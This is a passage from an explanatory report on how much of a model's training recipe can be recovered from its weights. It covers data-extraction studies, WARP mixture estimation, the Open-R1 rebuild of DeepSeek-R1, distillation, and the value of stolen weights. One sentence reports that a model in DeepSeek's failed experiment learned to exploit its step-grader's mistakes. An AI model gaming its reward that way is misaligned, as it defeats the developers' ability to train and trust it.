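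The average best score was 0.892 with the full opening of the chat format and 0.857 with only the marker for the start of a text. The format helped, but a typical output was still below the threshold. Neither average shows what a model that had never seen these examples would score, and that score could also be high because many textbook problems are alike. Barbero and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar texts had appeared in its earlier training, so a match doesn't always reveal which training stage the example came from.

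The evidence from reinforcement learning is more surprising, because this kind of training does not directly reward a model for learning the questions. Yet Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained this way on published math problems, reproduced some of them exactly, including one on finding the quotient of (3*z*⁴ − 4*z*³ + 5*z*² − 11*z* + 2)/(2 + 3*z*). Barbero and colleagues also compared the model with its base model and found that many training questions had become more likely, some rising in probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This comparison is better evidence than a similarity score because it separates the effect of the later training from what the base model had already learned.

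Even then, a question with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would turn up only about once in 100,000 attempts. The researchers could recognize it because they had the real dataset. An attacker without that dataset would have a large amount of plausible text and no reliable way to tell which parts were genuine. The text could still be useful, since Barbero and colleagues trained new models on what they had extracted.

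### Estimating the mixture of sources

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a fine-tuned model's training data came from each source, such as web pages, code or scientific papers. The method requires the base model, the fine-tuned model, a complete list of the possible sources, and some labeled examples from each.

WARP begins by creating 15 artificial models at evenly spaced points between the base model and the fine-tuned one:

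*θₜ* = (1 − *αₜ*) *θ*_base + *αₜ* *θ*_tuned

with *αₜ* rising from near 0 to near 1. These stand in for the intermediate versions that the developer never published. At each point, the program calculates how strongly each example would push the weights toward the fine-tuned model, and averages the results by source. If sports articles push hard in that direction, the fine-tuning data probably contained many of them.

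The program then converts this table of averages into shares, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network trained on other fine-tuned models with known mixtures. The network was generally more accurate, but an investigator would have to fine-tune those other models first.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on two small, older language models, BERT and GPT-2. They treated each category in four text collections, such as a news topic, as a separate source. For each collection, they drew up 40 random mixtures of its sources and fine-tuned the models on 5,000 texts per mixture. They trained the small network on 32 of the mixtures and tested it on the other eight, then rotated the split until they had tested on all 40.

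The measure was the mean absolute error, meaning the average gap between the true and estimated share of each source. The best version of WARP averaged 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, or 4.6 and 10.4 percentage points per source. These invented estimates show what errors of about that size could look like for a mixture of four news topics:

| Topic | True share | Estimate with error near 0.046 | Estimate with error near 0.104 | Equal shares |
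|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 50% | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Sports | 25% | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| Business | 15% | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| Science | 10% | 6% | 10% | 25% |
| Average error | | 4.5 points | 10 points | 12.5 points |

The first estimate is close enough to describe the mixture. The second puts sports ahead of world news and is only slightly better than guessing four equal shares. In the actual tests, guessing equal shares gave an average error of 0.154. WARP's error was lower by about 70 percent for BERT and a third for GPT-2.

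The averages also hide differences between the collections. Errors per source shrink when there are more sources, because each share is smaller. In the collection with ten categories, WARP's best error for GPT-2 was 0.063, only slightly below the 0.069 from guessing equal shares.

A simpler method also did well. It measures how much fine-tuning improved the model's predictions on each example, uses this to infer whether a similar text was probably in the training data, and counts the results by source. Its average errors were 0.063 for BERT and 0.141 for GPT-2, both higher than WARP's, but its error was lower in four of the eight combinations of model and collection. Huang and colleagues chose its cutoff to give the best detection accuracy, which an investigator who didn't know which texts were in the training data could not do.

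WARP can't detect a source missing from the list, because the shares it estimates for the listed sources always add up to 100 percent. The sources in these tests were also distinct categories, whereas web pages and scientific papers overlap. Huang and colleagues leave open whether a straight line between two sets of weights is still a useful approximation when a developer has trained a large model in several stages with different aims.

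### Recovering the training settings

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can predict training settings from weights, but gives no accuracy figures. It cites *Classifying the classifier* (2020), in which Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained about 16,000 small image networks with randomly chosen settings. They then trained other programs to pick the right setting from a short list, using a network's weights.

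For networks that shared one architecture, the best program could predict the dataset, the optimizer and several other settings fairly accurately, but not the batch size (the number of examples the network sees between updates). Most of the evidence about the optimizer was in a small group of weights, the constants that the early layers add to their results. The method for choosing the random starting weights left one of the clearest traces, even after training. Eilertsen and colleagues also varied the learning rate but did not try to predict it.

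As with the gpt-oss embeddings, the learning rate is hard to separate from the number of updates. In the line-fitting example, suppose *w* starts at 0 and each step adds the learning rate times (10 − 5*w*). With a learning rate of 0.1, three steps take *w* to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. One step with a learning rate of 0.175 also gives 1.75. After enough steps at any sensible rate, *w* ends up at 2. Time and temperature trade off similarly when a factory tempers steel.

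Picking an answer from a short list is also much easier than finding one without a list. In *MLDS* (2021), programs matched small networks to the datasets they were trained on. With five candidate datasets, the best program was right up to 100 percent of the time. With 100 candidates, it was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent expected from guessing. However, the programs had learned from 1,000 example networks for each candidate.

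Training a model like gpt-oss-120b 16,000 times would cost $67 billion at the $4.2 million per run assumed earlier, more than anyone could afford. An investigator could train small models instead, but would have to show that a setting leaves the same traces in a model thousands of times larger.

### When a correct guess proves little

In 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the raw weights of a small network and name the game it had learned to play. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on small image classifiers. Claude received all of a network's roughly 125,000 weights as plain text and had to identify, without tools, what images the network had learned from.

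Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the training data for two networks, with at least 90 percent confidence each time. But it gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food, and it described animal photographs for a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy. Claude's correct answers could have come partly from its knowledge that CIFAR-10 is a common choice for networks of this size.

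Ahmed checked this by changing the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network. The network worked as well as before, but its four vehicle classes were now in positions where the standard order has animals. Claude found that these outputs belonged together, which it could only have learned from the weights. It then gave them the animal names from the standard order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong.

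Some of Claude's other deductions did use the weights. Certain layers keep a running average that starts at 1, and each training step replaces a tenth of it with a new measurement. After three steps, 0.9³ or about 73 percent of the starting value is left. Claude used figures like this to infer correctly that one network had stopped training after about three steps. The trace soon fades, though, and after 100 steps less than 0.003 percent of the starting value would remain.

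Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and Claude might have done better with a calculator or a way to run the networks. But the warning applies to human investigators too. Anyone could guess that a large language model was trained on Wikipedia and public code, and would probably be right without examining the weights. A fair test therefore compares the investigator's answer with what a well-informed person would guess without the weights. The SELECT experiments use random passages as this kind of baseline, and the WARP tests use equal shares.

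### What nobody has recovered

The experiments on language models recovered some examples from later training, found substitutes for fine-tuning data, and estimated simple mixtures. SELECT and WARP both needed the base model. OpenAI released gpt-oss without its base model, so neither method can work on it as designed.

Nobody appears to have recovered the full recipe of a large model trained from scratch. Such a model starts from random weights, which developers rarely publish. Even with those weights, a text's effect on the model at the start of training is a poor guide to its effect months later, when the model has already learned most of what it could from the text. The training data could also come from far more sources than the ten categories in the largest WARP test, and the order in which the model was trained on them may matter.

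A developer could make the search harder by reordering a model's neurons and rescaling its weights before release, which would remove any evidence that depended on the position or size of particular weights. Han and colleagues explain that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's answers the same. Ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders. Some networks also allow a developer to rescale certain weights without affecting the output.

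Some parts of the work may leave no trace in the weights. Suppose one developer tries four learning rates that make training fail, deletes those runs, and succeeds with a fifth, while another developer picks the fifth rate on the first attempt. If they do everything else identically, they end up with the same file. A rival who copies that file can't tell from the weights whether the four failed runs happened or what went wrong in them, although a list of the failures could save the rival a great deal of money.

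The same is true of much of the software that runs a training cluster. It divides the calculations among thousands of chips, detects broken ones, and restarts the run from a saved copy after a crash. This doesn't change the weights as long as the arithmetic and its order stay the same. Different systems often round numbers slightly differently, which can change the final weights, but there is no known way to infer from those differences what software was used or how often the run broke down.

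## Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1 from its weights and paper

A rival who can't recover a training recipe from a model's weights may still find part of it in the developer's paper. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and a paper for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It did not release the training data or code. About a week later Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models, started a public project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing data and code.

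### What DeepSeek disclosed

The January paper outlined the main steps. DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model of 671 billion weights that it had already published, and taught it to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later version of the paper, explains the method in detail. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward *rᵢ*, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

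*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right, but the formula doesn't show how to find them.

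DeepSeek first used this method alone and called the result R1-Zero. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. It then had the improved model write solutions, and fine-tuned the base model on the correct ones along with other examples. It finished with more reinforcement learning.

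Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, the post that launched the project, noted that DeepSeek had not explained how it put together its reasoning data and that, without the training code, outsiders did not know which settings worked best.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. A critic complained in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* that the main text covered the training data in one sentence. The supplement is much more detailed. It gives the number of questions used in reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming and 22,000 in science, and describes how DeepSeek filtered its examples. It also gives learning rates, batch sizes and some of the instructions DeepSeek used to generate data.

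The supplement put the computing cost at $294,000, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. This figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, as well as the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The supplement also describes two failed approaches that would have left no trace in R1's weights. In one, a second model graded each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model in training learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. In the other, DeepSeek tried a search method from game-playing programs, but the search stalled because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game.

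DeepSeek still did not release the questions themselves, the roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples, or the text that trained the base model. The supplement lists only weights, code for running the model, usage guidelines, and a data sample. As of December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* recorded no training code. It also listed the later training data as undocumented, but this was out of date because the entry did not reflect the *Nature* paper.

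### The three steps of Open-R1

Hugging Face's *Open R1*, the project's page on GitHub, sets out a plan in three steps:

1. Use R1's output to train small models as good as the ones DeepSeek had released alongside R1.
2. Repeat the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, probably with large new sets of problems.
3. Take a base model through the whole multi-stage process.

Only the first step relied on distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects problems and has the teacher write out solutions, including the reasoning. A program checks the answers and discards the wrong ones. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the solutions that are left. For each token in a solution, the student calculates a probability *p* from the text before it, and training raises these probabilities by reducing

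loss = −Σ log *p*

Each token in a solution adds to the student's loss, by 1.61 if the student gave it a probability of 0.2 and by 0.69 if the probability was 0.5. The student can therefore learn from every token, whereas the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero scores only the whole answer. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek had used to train its base model. Distillation needs so little text because the student can already use language and do a good deal of mathematics.

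In May 2025 Hugging Face released 350,000 checked solutions that R1 had written to problems in mathematics, programming and science. It used them to fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek had used the same starting model for one of its own small models, so the two results are easy to compare. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
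|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 39.4 | 37.4 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a 1.4-point lead equals less than half a problem. Elsewhere on the same page, Hugging Face's measurements of DeepSeek's model differ from these figures by up to two points. The gap on MATH-500 is larger than two points, so Hugging Face came close to DeepSeek's result overall but did not fully match it.

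Checking the scores took some guesswork too. DeepSeek had averaged between 4 and 64 answers per question without specifying the number for each test, so Hugging Face chose its own numbers. For DeepSeek's largest distilled model, Hugging Face measured 63 percent on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 70. Hugging Face thinks the number of answers averaged probably explains such differences.

R1's weights contributed the most to this success, because Hugging Face could use them to generate the 350,000 solutions without knowing how DeepSeek had trained R1. The student model started from Alibaba's weights. The paper showed that fine-tuning on such solutions was enough to make a good small model, without reinforcement learning on the student. Hugging Face's staff assembled the data, wrote the training programs and found settings that worked.

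Hugging Face's training settings differed from DeepSeek's. Hugging Face went through its data five times with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, while DeepSeek went through more than twice as many examples two or three times, with a learning rate that started at 8 × 10⁻⁵.

Hugging Face had also published 100,000 of R1's solutions to competitive programming problems in March 2025. A 32-billion-weight student model trained on these solutions beat R1 on a set of very hard problems from international olympiads. A student model can evidently outperform its teacher in a narrow area, perhaps because its training concentrates on one kind of problem.

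Hugging Face has not reported completing the other two steps. In May 2026 the project's page still listed it as a work in progress, with only the first step marked complete. Ecosyste.ms' *Open R1*, a catalog entry from April 2026, shows that nobody had updated the code for about seven months. The project includes a working program for DeepSeek's kind of reinforcement learning, with example settings for small models, but it has not produced its own R1-Zero.

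The lack of progress doesn't show that the recipe can't be repeated. The page gives no reason for it. The reason could be money, since the computing for R1-Zero alone cost about $202,000, or a loss of interest as newer models appeared. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that replication attempts at other laboratories suggested the recipe worked well. But even completing all three steps would not have rebuilt R1 from raw text, because the plan starts from a base model that someone else trained.

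### How far a finished model can teach another

Running R1 produces text that can train other models, whereas a jet engine gives a copier a standard to test against but doesn't make blades for the next engine. DeepSeek used this method itself when it fine-tuned R1 on solutions written by an intermediate version.

DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning would improve a small model as much as fine-tuning on R1's solutions. It gave an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the result scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 40.2 percent on LiveCodeBench. The same starting model scored 72.6 and 57.2 percent when fine-tuned on R1's solutions instead. Even DeepSeek, which knew its own training method completely, got a better small model by training it on R1's answers than by repeating a version of R1-Zero's training.

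A company can collect such answers through a paid service without having the teacher's weights. In January 2025, media reports suggested that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included some AI-written text.

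The supplement offers some evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason without another reasoning model to copy. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. However, this result can't establish what went into R1.

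Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether distillation and other shortcuts could let a company compete with rivals that have ten times its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that distillation probably multiplies a follower's effective computing power several times, but not tenfold. The savings depend heavily on the test. For small models distilled from R1, Epoch AI found that distillation replaced several times as much general training when measured on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more when measured on a mathematics test.

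Broader comparisons found smaller savings. Olmo 3, an American model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training text, but its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. Epoch AI also cites OpenAI's small models, which people judge almost as good as the large ones they learned from. In direct comparisons, voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy, partly because savings in training text and weights can't be converted directly into savings in computing.

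Distillation also works less well as the student gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, while its students scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion weights, 55.5 percent with 7 billion and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. Some students do well on the tests their makers targeted but worse elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. A developer can also keep its best model private, so that followers have to learn from an older one. Epoch AI expects that companies wanting a model to reason well in many settings will still have to run their own reinforcement learning, for which they need the software, the problems and the computing power.

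Distillation is therefore mainly a way to catch up. The student's developer doesn't need to find out what the teacher was trained on, as the data-extraction experiments try to do, but also learns little about how to make the next teacher.

### How much a hidden recipe protects

Many people assume that a developer can publish a model's weights, or even have them stolen, and stay ahead as long as it keeps the training recipe secret. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), two contributors to the European Open Source AI Index, suggested that DeepSeek might be relying on this, since it could publish its techniques without much fear of competitors if its main advantage was its carefully chosen data.

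Accounts of training work support the idea that recipes are expensive to find. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes how Ai2, an American research institute, developed Tülu 3, a published recipe for the stages after general training. More than 20 people worked on it between July and November 2024. They evaluated about 1,000 versions of the model, most of them from experimental runs, and kept 100 to 600 chips in use for four or five months. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost roughly $0.6 million to $4.4 million.

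About 80 percent of the Tülu experiments used a model with 8 billion weights. A typical run used at most 32 chips for less than a day, which cost about $1,500 at the same price. Someone who knows which run worked can skip most of the others. Interconnects estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, and that two to four engineers could apply the Tülu approach. This is one practitioner's estimate, but it is consistent with how larger companies divide their computing. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, although they can read everything their rivals publish.

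The case against relying on secrecy is that much of the recipe is already public. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) calls models "open-recipe" when they are released with weights, training code, settings and data mixtures that others can reconstruct. Ai2's Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) and the Swiss model Apertus (70 billion) are both near the top of the August 2026 openness ranking published with Blankvoort and Dingemanse's essay. Open recipes also help people who want to improve a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) points out that weights are enough to measure what a model does, but that explaining why can require its data or training code.

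*Puro-2B* shows how cheaply a small group can now train a small model from scratch. Luo and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, trained a model with 2 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly from open datasets. They used 24 gaming graphics cards for the first ten days and 96 for another week. The computing cost just under $6,900, at about 31 cents per card per hour. On their 15 tests, the model beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, both about two years old by then.

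By the same accounting, repeating the training of SmolLM3, an open-recipe model with 3 billion weights, would cost $719,000. The comparison is loose because SmolLM3 is larger and the models differ in quality. The $6,900 also covers only the training run, not the experiments that led to the recipe or the researchers' time.

Some of the saving came from the order of the training text. In the second phase, Luo and colleagues put the better-rated text last, and at the end they averaged six late versions of the weights. They estimate that reaching the same scores with randomly ordered text and no averaging would have cost 2.4 times as much. The published recipe gives this order, which someone with only the finished weights would have had little chance of discovering.

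*Puro-2B* also drew on other people's models. It used the architecture of an Alibaba model almost unchanged, and its training text included some synthetic examples, so its success doesn't come entirely from public knowledge of how to train.

The scale is also far below that of the leading models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token, which gives 1.7 × 10²² for *Puro-2B*. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, about 240 times as many, and R1 is almost two years old. Nobody has shown that an open recipe can match the strongest models of 2026. Training on tens of thousands of chips causes problems that may never arise on a cluster of 96, and public recipes can't include solutions that only the largest companies have needed to find.

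Even near the frontier, secrecy has sometimes delayed competitors only briefly. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing the recipe, yet several companies had reasoning models within months. Copying explains only part of this, since DeepSeek's experiments with Qwen2-Math-7B predate o1. Knowing that o1 worked probably helped too, because it showed other companies that the approach was worth paying for.

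A secret recipe seems to protect a lead for months more often than for years. It protects a company better when its rivals have little computing power to search for their own recipe. A rival that obtained the recipe would still need the chips to use it, as RAND noted in its comparison of stolen weights and stolen insights.

### A model that can do AI research

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee says he wrote in haste, argues that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but not much else about how to make it. One of the two exceptions he allows is that a thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them, if the developer had trained it on internal documents. One reader doubted that current models had learned such secrets, and the thief would have trouble telling real ones from plausible ones the model had made up.

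In his other exception, a company has a private model that makes its AI research five times faster. Even if the model contained no information about how it was trained, whoever stole it could use it to speed up their own research, so a country that was behind might overtake the leader. Unlike a captured bomber, the weights would then help supply process knowledge, because the model could propose experiments, write the training code and work out why a run had failed.

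Leading companies already use their models to speed up AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. It added that the gains could widen the lead of companies with a lot of computing power, because they can run more of the best models.

If a model instantly did a quarter of a company's research and everything else took as long as before, the research as a whole would go 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times as fast. The fivefold speed-up in Banerjee's example would require the model to do 80 percent of the work instantly, or to make people much faster at the work they still did themselves.

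A thief would also get less from such a model than its developer does. The developer can give it the company's code, data and records of earlier experiments, and have it supervised by researchers who can tell a promising result from a fluke. The weights include none of these. A capable model could rebuild some of the code and rediscover some of the methods, but it would need chips to test its ideas.

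R1-Zero's training occupied 512 chips for 198 hours. A group with that many chips could do at most 44 such runs a year, no matter how many ideas its AI model generated, and it would need some of the chips to run that model. Most experiments can be much smaller, as they were for Tülu 3, but small experiments can mislead. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and their AIME scores did not improve. Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, perhaps because Alibaba had already trained it heavily on mathematics. DeepSeek saw large gains only after it moved to models with 32 billion weights or more, so a researcher with access only to DeepSeek's two smaller models, whether a person or an AI, could reasonably have given up on reinforcement learning.
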